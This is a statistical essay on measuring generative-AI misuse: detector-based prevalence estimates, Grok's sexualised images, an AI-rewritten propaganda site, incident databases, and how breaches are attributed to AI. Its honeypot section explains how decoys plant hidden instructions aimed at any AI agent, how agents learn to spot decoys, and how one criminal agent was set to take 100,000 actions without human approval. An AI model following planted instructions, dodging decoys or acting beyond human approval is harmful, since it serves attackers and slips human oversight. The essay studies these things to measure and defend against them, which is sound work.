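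AI text was also more common on obscure websites, appearing on 27.5% of pages in the least central group and 11.6% in the most central. The most central group has about 4% of the pages but 30% of the total PageRank, which measures how often someone following links at random would land on a site. If AI's share in the groups with no published figure lies between the figures for neighbouring groups, AI text makes up roughly 16% to 21% when pages are weighted by PageRank, compared with 24% when every page counts equally. Readers also reach sites through search engines and apps, so the weighted share is only a rough guide to what they see.

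This study and Pew's used the same archive and the same free detector, one month apart, but this study's figure for English pages is 33% and Pew's is 10%. That gap is much larger than either study's margin of error.

Pew didn't correct for detector error. Its detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it caught 72.5% of AI pages, correcting for both error rates raises Pew's estimate only from 10% to 12.6%. The detector would have to miss about 72% of AI pages for the corrected estimate to reach 33%. Pew's threshold was probably stricter, since it flagged fewer pre-ChatGPT pages, and a stricter threshold misses more AI text. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, which may have less AI writing.

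The lower figure has some support, because Pew ran 62,370 pages through a commercial version of the detector and got similar overall shares. But the same company makes both versions, so they could make the same errors. The higher figure also calls for caution. It depends almost entirely on Open Pangram, because the second detector was barely better than chance on web pages. The two studies are good evidence that AI text is increasing, but its current level remains uncertain by a factor of about three.

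Neither study measures misuse, because both count AI-generated content regardless of its purpose. A roofing company that rewrites its home page with a chatbot adds to the total as much as a fake news site does.

### How much misleading content is synthetic

Studies of harmful content often collect misleading posts and measure what share of them are AI-generated. This doesn't show how often AI-generated posts are misleading. If 2% of misleading posts are AI-generated, the share of AI-generated posts that are misleading could be tiny or large, depending on how many other AI-generated posts there are.

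An early study of this kind by Corsi and colleagues used Community Notes from December 2022 to September 2023. X users write these notes to add context to posts they consider misleading. The researchers searched the notes for terms such as "deepfake", checked the posts by hand, and found about 560 with synthetic images or video. Such posts peaked at over 0.6% of posts with notes in March 2023, just after the release of the image generator Midjourney V5, and later settled at around 0.2%.

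That percentage describes only noted posts, which are a small and unusual part of X. Users have to recognize that an image is synthetic before they write a note saying so, so the most convincing fakes are probably missing. Also, 89 of the 682 posts that matched the search had disappeared before the researchers could check them. The study is now mainly of historical interest because image generators have improved a lot since 2023.

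It also shows that weighting posts by views can give a few of them a large influence on the results. The synthetic posts had over 1.5 billion views, and three of them accounted for about 14% of the total. All three were harmless images, including a picture of an imaginary Netflix-themed restaurant.

In *Beyond speculation*, Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) looked for machine-generated text in several datasets of disinformation and propaganda. The main dataset contains social media posts in many languages, matched to claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. Their combined detector flagged 0.93% of the posts from 2021 and 1.85% of those from 2023. In their tests, at least 93% of the detector's flags were correct, so they concluded that AI had generated or modified at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts.

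That step is wrong because the share of flags that are correct depends on how common machine text is. The 93% came from a test set in which half of the texts were machine-written. On a test set of social media posts, the detector caught 49.9% of the machine-written posts and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the human-written ones. With these rates, the correction gives a prevalence of about 1.6% in 2023, and fewer than half of the flags would be correct. Error rates from other test sets give prevalence estimates from zero to 3.1%.

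A better approach is to treat the 2021 posts as a control, since few people were using language models to write posts then. If all of the 2021 flags were false and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the 2023 figure is (1.85 − 0.93) / (49.9 − 0.93), or about 1.9%. The original estimate may therefore be about right, but the increase since 2021 is better evidence for it than the detector's test results. A separate calculation in the same paper gives at least 1.5% with one detector and 15% with another, so the result depends heavily on which detector is used.

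The detector also flagged 3.3% of fake articles and 2.6% of real ones in a dataset of news about US elections. Publishers of false news thus seem to have used AI only slightly more than other publishers in 2023, if at all.

### Hotline reports of abuse imagery

For child sexual abuse images, ordinary researchers have to rely on authorised hotlines such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in the UK and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the US. Trained analysts at these hotlines can look at the images, and a confirmed case is strong evidence that the material exists. The IWF's rising count of AI-generated images is therefore a serious warning.

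The number of reports depends on how many images exist, how many of them someone finds, and how many of the found images are reported. It has no defined population, so it isn't an estimate of prevalence. Reports can jump when a large company starts scanning its users' files, even if there are no more images than before, and can fall when offenders move to private chats, even if the number of images is growing. The number of reports also differs from the number of images found, because one report may contain thousands of images and the same image may appear in thousands of reports. Analysts may also record some realistic synthetic images as photographs.

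Lai and colleagues suggest comparing the volume of material reported to NCMEC, and investigators' success at finding real children, before and after generative AI arrived. The success rate directly measures one of the harms, which is that investigators may waste time searching for children who don't exist. The comparison would have to account for changes in who reports and how.

Research on images of adults has similar gaps. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of sexual AI images on the forum 4chan, argues that earlier research overlooked victims who aren't celebrities. Their images are scattered across many places, few people share them, and the public pays them little attention.

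A survey can reach some of those victims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% (about 350 people) said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. The survey includes images that never appeared in public, but it misses victims who don't know the images exist.

### The Grok estimates of January 2026

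In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so for a short time researchers could measure this source of sexualised imagery unusually well. They didn't need a detector because every image from the account was synthetic.

*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports analyses by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) provides a third.

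| Analysis | Images examined | What it counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 3.0 million in 11 days |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000, published on 5 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% | None |

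The percentages are more consistent than they look. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women. That works out to about 43% of all the images, close to the newspaper's 41%. CCDH used a wider definition and a slightly longer period.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts behind CCDH's totals. The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, and multiplying their share by about 4.6 million images gives 3.0 million, with a sampling error of about 30,000 either way. The sample contained 101 images that appeared to show children, which gives an estimated total of 23,338 and a 95% interval of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

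These intervals leave out classification errors, which matter most for the rare category. If the AI-assisted analysis wrongly placed 0.25% of the other images in that category, those errors would account for about half of its 101 images. For a category this rare, people need to check every flagged image and audit a sample of the rest.

CCDH didn't look at the original photographs or the users' requests, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The 3.0 million figure therefore counts sexualised images, and the number made without consent is lower by an unknown amount. Stricter definitions and narrower samples gave much smaller figures. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites an estimate of about one non-consensual image a minute in the stream that the company Copyleaks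 observed on 31 December, at the very start of the surge. CCDH's total works out at 190 sexualised images a minute.

These totals cover only Grok's public posts. X restricted image generation in those posts on 8 January and later tightened the rules, but people could still make sexual content in private on Grok's app and website. Indicator reports that the IWF found people had also used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

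### From exposure to effect

For propaganda, the number of items is only the beginning of a calculation:

total effect = items × views per item × average effect per view

A model could increase the number of articles tenfold without changing their total effect, if the same readers divide their attention among them. Experiments on consenting participants can estimate the effect per view, but the number of articles and the views per article have to come from real campaigns.

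In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a campaign that started using a language model partway through. DC Weekly was a fake American news site with ties to Russia. Until September 2023, it copied articles from other outlets, mainly The Gateway Pundit and RT, almost word for word. From 20 September, it used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because one article included a notice that GPT-3 had generated it. Other articles contained leaked instructions, such as one to be cynical about NATO and the US government.

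The researchers downloaded an almost complete record of the site and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. The researchers left the two months before the change out of this comparison because output had dropped then, which would have exaggerated the increase.

They also report that the site covered a wider range of topics. One measure, average per-article entropy, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows that individual articles touched on more topics, which doesn't mean the site as a whole covered more. The wider choice of source outlets is better evidence for their claim.

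To test persuasion, the researchers randomly selected ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Articles from both periods increased agreement with their main claims. The earlier articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. This is a demanding comparison for the model, because people at established partisan outlets wrote the earlier articles.

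The increase in output is convincing for this site, although Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other changes inside the operation may have contributed. The persuasion result is weaker. A non-significant difference doesn't prove that the articles were equally persuasive, and the study tested only ten from each period, a small sample of what the site published. Participants also read the articles for a survey, whereas many real readers would have seen only a headline. The model is several generations old, so newer ones may write more persuasively.

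The study has no data on how many people read the AI-written articles. The articles seem to have served mainly to make the site look real when it published invented stories. One such story, that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress. The study can't show whether the story would have spread as far if the site had been full of copied articles instead of AI-written ones.

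Even so, it goes further than most earlier research. Lai and colleagues reviewed 86 papers and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harms of generative AI to the information environment. Only nine claimed to measure impact, and all nine were one-off laboratory studies, such as tests of whether people could tell AI content from human content. Wack and colleagues measured a real campaign's output, but they too had to use a survey to measure its effect on readers.

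Lai and colleagues think impact is easier to measure where good records exist from before generative AI, as they do for fraud. They suggest looking at scams in which criminals imitate the voice or face of someone the victim knows. The victim can ask that person afterwards whether the call was real, so researchers don't need a detector, and the money lost directly measures the harm. Researchers could also study sudden policy changes. When a platform restricts an image generator, for instance, they could compare victims' reports before and after the change with those on platforms that changed nothing.

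## Counting incidents and attacks from outside

Researchers without access to an AI provider's data or a platform's posts can still count misuse from records kept by journalists, regulators, police, security firms and people who run decoy computers. Each of these sources misses some kinds of events entirely.

| Source | How an event enters the record | Events that never enter |
|---|---|---|
| Press-based incident databases | A journalist reports it, and an editor or a program adds the story | Harm nobody noticed, victims who stay silent, cases too ordinary to be news |
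| Reports to regulators and police | A victim notices the harm and has a duty or a reason to report it | Undetected break-ins, harm outside the authority's remit, victims who are ashamed or expect no help |
| Security firms' case data | A client's software raises an alarm, or a victim hires investigators | Attacks on most individuals and on organisations that buy no such service |
| Decoy computers | An attacker finds the decoy and tries to use it | Attacks on chosen targets, frauds against people, attackers who recognise the decoy |

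Most of these records also contain little information about whether the attacker used AI, because the victim of a break-in usually sees only the damage. An AI provider, by contrast, can read the attacker's requests, and a hotline analyst can examine an abuse image.

### What the press could see in 2023

Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), from Google DeepMind and two other Google teams, made an early count of reported misuse. Their paper, *Generative AI Misuse*, covers 191 cases that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. They found the cases with a tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites, and with their own keyword search. Two researchers read each report independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

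In nearly nine out of ten cases, people used the ordinary abilities of AI tools rather than attacking the AI systems themselves. Impersonation was the most common tactic. The most common goals were manipulating opinion (27%), making money from products and services (21%) and fraud (18%). Another 15% were demonstrations by researchers. The paper describes these as shares of cases, but its table counts tactics, 249 in all, so a case that involved three tactics counts three times.

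Only three of the 249 entries had a cyberattack as their goal. This is weak evidence that such attacks were rare, because code that a model wrote for an intruder looks much like other code and is harder to recognize as AI misuse than a fake phone call from a president. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that covert operations and less noticeable harms were probably underreported. The study is now useful mainly as a record of what journalists noticed in the first year of widespread generative AI.

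### The study of 1,901 incidents

Three public databases collect reports of harm involving AI. People choose the entries in the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, while the OECD's monitor groups news stories automatically. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined all three and found 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and September 2026.

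To remove duplicates, they first merged records that shared a database number or a link to the same article. They then grouped records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, and used a language model to identify which ones described the same event. The model kept uncertain matches separate because a wrong merger would erase an incident, so some duplicates probably remain.

The researchers wanted to know whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm that later occurred. They could check this for the 1,901 incidents in which a company involved had filed reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission both before and after the event.

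Claude Opus 5.5 classified the incidents. On a sample of 100, its agreement with a human coder was 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. A smaller Claude model reclassified 10% of the incidents. The two models agreed well on the type of risk (0.88 to 0.90) but less well on who had deployed the system (0.66 to 0.84). The human check is stronger evidence because models from the same company may make the same mistakes.

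Half of the 1,901 incidents involved a type of risk that the company did not disclose before or after the event. For fraud, scams and manipulation, the share was 42%. In their filings, companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, so filings can't replace press reports as a source.

The 1,901 incidents are a poor sample of misuse. Deliberate misuse accounts for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901, or about 150 cases. The main reason is that 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse records name no organisation that provided or deployed the AI. Victims of voice cloning, for example, seldom learn which program the criminal used. The matched sample also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any publicly listed company except Alphabet.

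Even the full set is unreliable for short-term trends. Only 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents have a recorded date for when the harm began. The others are dated by their database entries, so a sudden rise could partly reflect when journalists became interested.

### The study of 1,331 child-related incidents

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same three databases to study harm to children. Of their 1,331 incidents, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor. They counted events with a credible risk of harm as well as events where harm had occurred.

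Two researchers classified the incidents by hand and then resolved their disagreements through discussion. Before that discussion, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) on a random sample of 150 incidents was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for what had gone wrong. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, and Jiao and colleagues treat their findings on causes as provisional.

Sexualised depictions and sexual exploitation accounted for 447 incidents, about a third of the total. Across all types of harm, the researchers gave "malicious use" as the main cause of 228 incidents. The most common cause, with 398 incidents, was the use of AI in ways that violated expectations for the setting, such as a chatbot that discusses adult topics with 13-year-olds.

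These categories make it hard to count misuse. Each incident has only one main cause, and malicious use is the main cause of only 100 of the 447 sexual incidents. Some of the other 347 probably involved deliberate misuse too. The coders also had particular trouble separating malicious use from improper use, and any count of misuse depends on that distinction.

The press is more likely to report a sudden, shocking event than a harm that builds up slowly in private, so the corpus can't show that sexualised images are more common than, for example, emotional dependence on a chatbot. Jiao and colleagues point out that no mandatory reporting channel exists for child-related AI incidents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to authorities, but not to the public, and these reports have no separate fields for harm to children.

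### Decoys for AI hackers

A honeypot is a decoy computer that its owner puts online to attract attackers. It has no ordinary users, so almost every login attempt is unwanted. This avoids most of the false alarms that an AI provider's filters raise, but the owner still has to work out whether the attacker is a script, a person or an AI agent.

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, built a test for detecting AI agents at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks. They hid instructions in the text that their decoys displayed, such as telling any language model to send back a particular command. An ordinary script can't act on such an instruction, and a person needs several seconds to read it and type a reply. The researchers' own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds. A session counted as a potential AI agent if it followed the instruction, and as a confirmed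 one if it also did so quickly. Speed alone was not enough, because most scripts are just as fast.

In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents. The project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, shows 16,629,593 attempts, 14 potential agents and three confirmed agents in its latest counts, which run to December 2025.

That is one potential agent in about 1.2 million attempts. It doesn't mean that one attacker in 1.2 million used AI, because an attacker who runs a simple script thousands of times an hour adds far more to the total than an agent that breaks in once. A single address made more than 156,000 attempts, and all 14 potential detections came from seven addresses.

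The test also misses any agent that ignores the hidden instruction. If only one in ten agents followed it, the 14 detections would represent about 140 sessions. Developers now train models to resist such instructions, so the share that follow them has probably fallen since the researchers calibrated their test on GPT-4o agents. A model that reasons before responding may be too slow to count as confirmed. The test was not meant to detect a person who asks a chatbot to write an attack script and then runs the script themselves.

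Many attackers also don't stay long enough for a decoy to test them. Help Net Security's *Non-interactive SSH attacks dominate after login* (2026) describes 11 decoys that researchers at the Czech Technical University ran for 15 days in May and June 2026. In 99.23% of 177,622 sessions, the attacker logged in, ran one command and left. None of the sessions contained an AI model's name, but an AI-written scanner wouldn't need to include one.

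Some attackers check whether a machine is a decoy before attacking it. In 2,178 of the Czech sessions, they did this by setting the machine a small task, such as arithmetic. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI agent that correctly identified common decoys 97% of the time when its prompt listed the clues to look for, and 19% of the time without that list. As more agents learn to avoid decoys, the number of attacks recorded by decoys could fall while real attacks increase.

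### Better evidence that an attacker is an AI agent

An attacker's own label is poor evidence of whether an AI agent is involved. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) reports that a shopping site received 414,210 visits in one October week from traffic that used the name of a popular AI agent. The traffic came from an operation that was trying stolen passwords in bulk. The article also reports that real AI agents visited a telecom company's sites disguised as an ordinary web browser. They were exposed when almost all of them switched to a new browser version within 48 hours, while the company's human customers took about two weeks.

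An attacker's behaviour can be more informative. In a 2026 study of its decoy network, Amazon's cloud division AWS describes an attacker that found an unfamiliar set of software tools and used one correctly 348 milliseconds after reading their descriptions. It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error, changing its approach when an action failed. According to Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty*, AWS reasoned that a person would have needed hours to understand the tools, and that a fixed script could have matched the speed but couldn't have used tools it wasn't written for.

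AWS had only moderate confidence that this was an autonomous agent, and that level of confidence seems right. A script that searches tool descriptions for promising words might have made the first call, and 348 milliseconds is quick even for a language model. The later changes of approach are harder to explain with a script. The attacker also paused for 30 to 68 seconds when it changed strategy, as one would expect from a model working out a new plan.

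Symantec got more direct evidence from a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. Criminals look for such services so that their agents can run on someone else's model for free. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* reports that one agent connected to the decoy and sent its full instructions, which described about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. This leaves little doubt that the attackers had built an AI agent, but it doesn't show how many victims the agent had, because the decoy never ran the agent's tools.

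Pasquini and colleagues try to identify which model an attacking agent uses. Their decoys offer something valuable, such as login details, but first require the agent to write a short text, such as a description of a software change. Models differ in wording and in the details they include, so a classifier can compare the text with samples from known models. Using this comparison and any model name the agent gave, the researchers identified the correct model out of 15 about 90% of the time. When they told agents to give a false name, the writing still helped identify the model.

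The 90% figure comes from experiments in which every attacker was an AI agent running one of the 15 models. A real attacker may use a model outside that list or may not be an AI, so the method is better at identifying which model an agent uses than at establishing that the attacker is an agent.

### Autumn 2026 as a problem in attribution

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of these breaches are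 thought to involve AI, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026).

The Japanese figures amount to about 52 reports a day in October and fewer than seven in the spring, roughly an eightfold rise. But reports are the end of a chain:

reports = attempts × success per attempt × share of successes noticed × share of those reported

If the number of attempts, the success rate and the reporting rate each doubled, the number of reports would rise eightfold. AI could be responsible for all, some or none of those increases.

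| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Why that evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | An agent's instructions or logs, or quick and correct use of unfamiliar systems | AI may have replaced manual work in attacks that would have happened anyway |
| More attackers | More unrelated groups of servers, tools and payment accounts | One group can look like several, and AI may be what let the newcomers in |
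| More reporting | More old or minor breaches among the reports, with no similar rise at decoys | A real wave of attacks also makes organisations more alert |
| A shared software flaw | The same product or supplier behind many reports, and a fall once users install the fix | AI may have found the flaw or helped attackers exploit it faster |

Investigators should check for a shared cause first, because it's the easiest to see. If attackers break into one company that stores data for 300 others, the regulator could receive hundreds of reports about a single attack. Grouping the 830 reports by supplier, software product and date of intrusion would show how many separate events they represent. The date of intrusion matters because organisations may discover in October that someone broke in months earlier.

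Decoys can help rule out a change in reporting, since they record attacks whether or not anyone reports them. AWS found that attempts to exploit known flaws in technologies other than AI rose by about 80% between the first and third quarters of 2026, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). A change in willingness to report can't explain that increase. However, the increase is far smaller than the rise in Japan, and the data cover a worldwide network and stop before October. The article's headline figure of almost 800% is for attacks on AI software, which people can easily mistake for attacks by AI.

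To estimate how many of the breaches involved AI, investigators could examine a random sample of the reports. Suppose they study 100 and find direct evidence of AI in 20, good evidence against it in 30, and too little evidence to decide in 50. Then between 20% and 70% of the sampled breaches involved AI. If the investigators published only the 20% figure, they would be counting the 50 undecided breaches as breaches without AI.

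They also need the same figure for the spring. Suppose AI was involved in 10% of the breaches reported then and 50% of those reported in October. Reported breaches without AI would have risen from about six a day to 26, so AI agents could not account for the whole rise. If the number without AI had stayed at six a day, AI would be a much stronger explanation.

The NCSC's statement is more specific than the Japanese count because it describes how the attackers used AI. The NCSC also says the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This fits with AI helping attackers to automate known methods. But "a marked rise" is not a number, so it can't be used to calculate how much of the increase AI caused. On the evidence so far, AI agents probably contributed to the rise in attacks that autumn, but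 their share of it is unknown.

### Estimating the incidents that no list contains

The overlap between two lists of the same kind of incident can help estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second group and count how many are marked.

Suppose one list has 120 incidents, another has 80, and 20 appear on both. The first list contains 20 of the second list's 80 incidents, or 25%. If it also contains 25% of all incidents, the total is 120 / 0.25 = 480. The general formula is:

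estimated total = (length of first list × length of second list) / number in common

The two lists together contain 180 different incidents (120 + 80 − 20), so about 300 of the estimated 480 are on neither. The overlap of 20 is partly due to chance, which alone gives the total a 95% interval of roughly 350 to 660.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Press-based databases break this assumption because they draw on the same newspapers. Allmendinger and colleagues could use shared article links to find duplicates between databases. Suppose two independent lists of the same lengths would have shared only 10 incidents, and the other 10 matches occurred because both databases drew on the same news stories. The correct estimate would then be 120 × 80 / 10 = 960, twice the original.

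Incidents that never reach the press cause a second error in the same direction. If the press covers a third of all incidents and both lists draw only on press reports, then 480 is at best an estimate of the incidents the press covered, and the real total would be 1,440. A third press-based list wouldn't reveal the other 960.

Missed matches have the opposite effect. If the researchers fail to recognise five of the 20 common incidents because the two lists describe them differently, the overlap falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 640. Keeping records separate when a match is doubtful is a cautious way to remove duplicates, but it makes a capture-recapture estimate too high.

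The estimate is more reliable when incidents reach the lists in different ways, as with a bank's fraud records and a survey of the public. Bank and police records are a less suitable pair. If the bank tells its customers to contact the police, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. If victims who get their money back from the bank don't report to the police, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. With three or more lists, researchers can model some of these links, but they still can't count break-ins that no victim discovers.

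## Drawing conclusions about risk from the results

To turn a success rate or a count of real misuse into a claim about marginal risk, an evaluator has to compare the expected harm with and without the model.

Suppose that without the model, criminals attempt a type of fraud 1,000 times a year, succeed in 2% of attempts and take $50,000 per success. With the model, they make 1,250 attempts a year, succeed in 3% of them and take the same amount per success.

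harm without the model = 1,000 × 2% × $50,000 = $1,000,000

harm with the model = 1,250 × 3% × $50,000 = $1,875,000

added harm = $875,000

An evaluator who measured the two success rates and assumed that the number of attempts stayed the same would estimate the added harm at $500,000.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend reporting uplift as the ratio of people's performance with AI to their performance without it. Ratios make it easier to compare tasks that are scored differently, but they don't show how many more attempts succeed. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% is a ratio of 10 but adds only about one success in every 1,100 attempts. A rise from 20% to 30% is a ratio of 1.5 but adds one in every ten. Readers therefore need both success rates as well as the ratio.

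### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

As with the espionage group that used Claude, finding AI in a real attack doesn't show that the attack needed it.

Success rates from a randomised test give a rough estimate of what share of successful AI-assisted attacks needed AI. If 40% of attempts succeed with AI and 30% succeed without it, then about 30 of every 40 successes with AI would have happened anyway. The other ten, or 25%, needed AI. The share is higher if AI also spoils some attacks that would otherwise have worked. The calculation doesn't show which ten needed AI, and it leaves out attacks that AI only made faster or larger.

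Comparing real attackers who use AI with those who don't is less reliable, because the two groups may differ in skill. If more skilled attackers adopt AI first, the group using AI will succeed more often even when the AI gives them no help.

An evaluator can instead compare crime levels before and after a model's release, using a crime that the model doesn't help with as a baseline. Suppose that monthly reports of one fraud rise from 100 to 150 after the release, while reports of a similar fraud that AI doesn't help with rise from 100 to 120. If both would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the model accounts for about 30 extra reports a month, not 50. Even this figure is too high if some criminals switched from the second fraud to the first, because switching lowers the second count and raises the first.

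### Automating a fifth of an attacker's work

NIST gives a simple example of how to move from a capability to a change in risk. A model automates a task that takes up 20% of the time an attacker spends on each operation. If an operation used to take ten days, it now takes eight, so in 40 days the attacker can carry out five operations instead of four. That is 25% more:

new number of attacks ÷ old number = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 1.25

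If nothing else changes, harm also rises by 25%. For a type of attack that causes $400 million of harm a year, the added risk is $100 million a year. NIST suggests that the starting figure include what attackers take, indirect losses and the cost of defences.

The 25% increase assumes perfect efficiency. An attacker who spends half a day checking the model's work saves only a day and a half per operation, which allows about 18% more attacks. The increase could be much smaller if something else limits the number of attacks, such as the time it takes to launder the money.

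NIST's point about cheaper attacks implies that harm could rise by less than 25% if the extra attacks are on harder targets, or by more if there are new attackers. If the 25 extra attacks in every 125 succeed half as often as the rest, harm rises by 12.5%. If the number of attackers also grows by 20% and the newcomers do as well as everyone else, harm rises by 35% in total (1.2 × 1.125 = 1.35). The same time saving could therefore add $50 million or $140 million a year, depending on how often the extra attacks succeed and how many new attackers there are, which a test of the model doesn't measure.

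### What an absence of events supports

If a model fails in all 300 independent trials of an attack, its true success rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the probability of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the 95% upper limit on p is about 1%. The shortcut for audits, 3 divided by the sample size, also gives 1%.

An upper limit of 1% may not be reassuring, because it allows for up to 100 successes a year if criminals make 10,000 attempts. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 trials without a success.

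The trials also have to be independent. If the tester made 30 attempts on each of ten systems, and each system was either open to the attack or immune to it, the 300 attempts provide no more information than ten attempts would, and the upper limit is 26%. Any such limit applies only to the tested model, tools, targets and budget.

Small control groups cause a related problem for uplift ratios. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that needs the highest level of scrutiny. But if none of 20 people in a control group succeeds, the true success rate without AI could still be as high as 14%, yet a single success among 20 people with AI would make the ratio infinite.

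For monitoring, the upper limit on the number of cases depends on the detection rate. Suppose a provider detects one in ten cases of some misuse and has found none this year. If there were 30 cases, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.9^30, or about 4%, so there could still have been about 30 cases. The detection rate is often uncertain. At 20% the limit is about 13 cases, and at 5% it is about 58. If the provider cannot detect a kind of misuse, finding no cases sets no limit.

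### Why rare catastrophes need other evidence

Waiting for observed misuse works tolerably for fraud, where cases are frequent and each does limited damage, but observed misuse can't be the main evidence about a harm that is both rare and catastrophic.

If an attack would kill 100,000 people and a model raises its probability from 1% to 2% a year, the model adds an expected 1,000 deaths a year. Yet the chance of ten years without an attack is 90% at the lower probability and 82% at the higher one, so ten attack-free years would barely help anyone tell which is right. Ruling out 2% with 95% confidence would take almost 150 years without an attack. Developers replace their models long before then, and the first clear evidence of the higher risk might be an attack that kills many people.

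For such harms, NIST suggests multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood that the model causes, and taking both figures from past cases or from several independent expert estimates. Observations can still help if they cover earlier and more frequent events, such as failed attempts or requests for help with one step. Much of the remaining evidence has to come from controlled tests, which will be proxies for the most dangerous tasks.

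### Calibrating a proxy against close matches

A proxy's score says little about real misuse until someone has compared the two. Where a close-match test is safe, an evaluator can do this by running several models on both the proxy and the close match. These invented results are for six models:

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on security puzzles | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
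| Success in authorised attacks | 4% | 6% | 5% | 14% | 12% | 19% |

A straight line fits these results well, with an R² of 0.84, meaning that the puzzle scores explain 84% of the variation in real success. That figure is inflated because the line was fitted to the same six points. A fairer check, predicting each model's result from a line fitted to the other five, gives an out-of-sample R² of about 0.77.

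Suppose a seventh model scores 90% on the puzzles. The line predicts a 23% success rate in authorised attacks, but the 95% range for the prediction runs from about 12% to 35%. The range is wide because the line is fitted to only six models, none of which scored above 70%. Even this range is valid only if the relationship stays a straight line at higher scores. Evaluators most want predictions for new models, which usually score beyond the range of the old ones.

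When evaluators aren't allowed to run a close-match test, they have to calibrate the proxy on a similar task. For example, they could check whether a quiz on laboratory problems predicts success in several kinds of laboratory work with harmless agents. The more kinds of work for which it does, the more plausible it is that the quiz would also predict success in the dangerous kind, though that prediction remains untested.

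Vaccaro and colleagues also propose predicting a new model's uplift from a set of ordinary benchmark scores, so that developers need new trials with people only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift is high. This would save months of work, but so far there is little data for fitting such a formula. Their review of earlier public studies found uplift ratios between 0.94 and 2.5 on a mixture of tasks, and several studies didn't disclose how many people took part.

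### Whether an R² of 0.25 is enough

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a proxy if its out-of-sample R² is above 0.25, which can leave a typical error of 17 percentage points. In the appendix to their paper, they recommend a much lower minimum, a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the real task. That is equivalent to an R² of only about 0.06, because the R² of a straight-line fit is the square of the correlation.

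Suppose that proxy scores and real uplift both follow bell curves, and that the 10% of cases with the highest real uplift are the most concerning. Some of those cases will have below-average proxy scores, so an evaluator who relied on the proxy would probably pass them.

| Requirement | R² | Most dangerous 10% that score below average on the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.25 (appendix) | 0.06 | About 33% |
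| R² of 0.25 (main text) | 0.25 | About 16% |
| A stricter mark, for comparison | 0.64 | About 2% |

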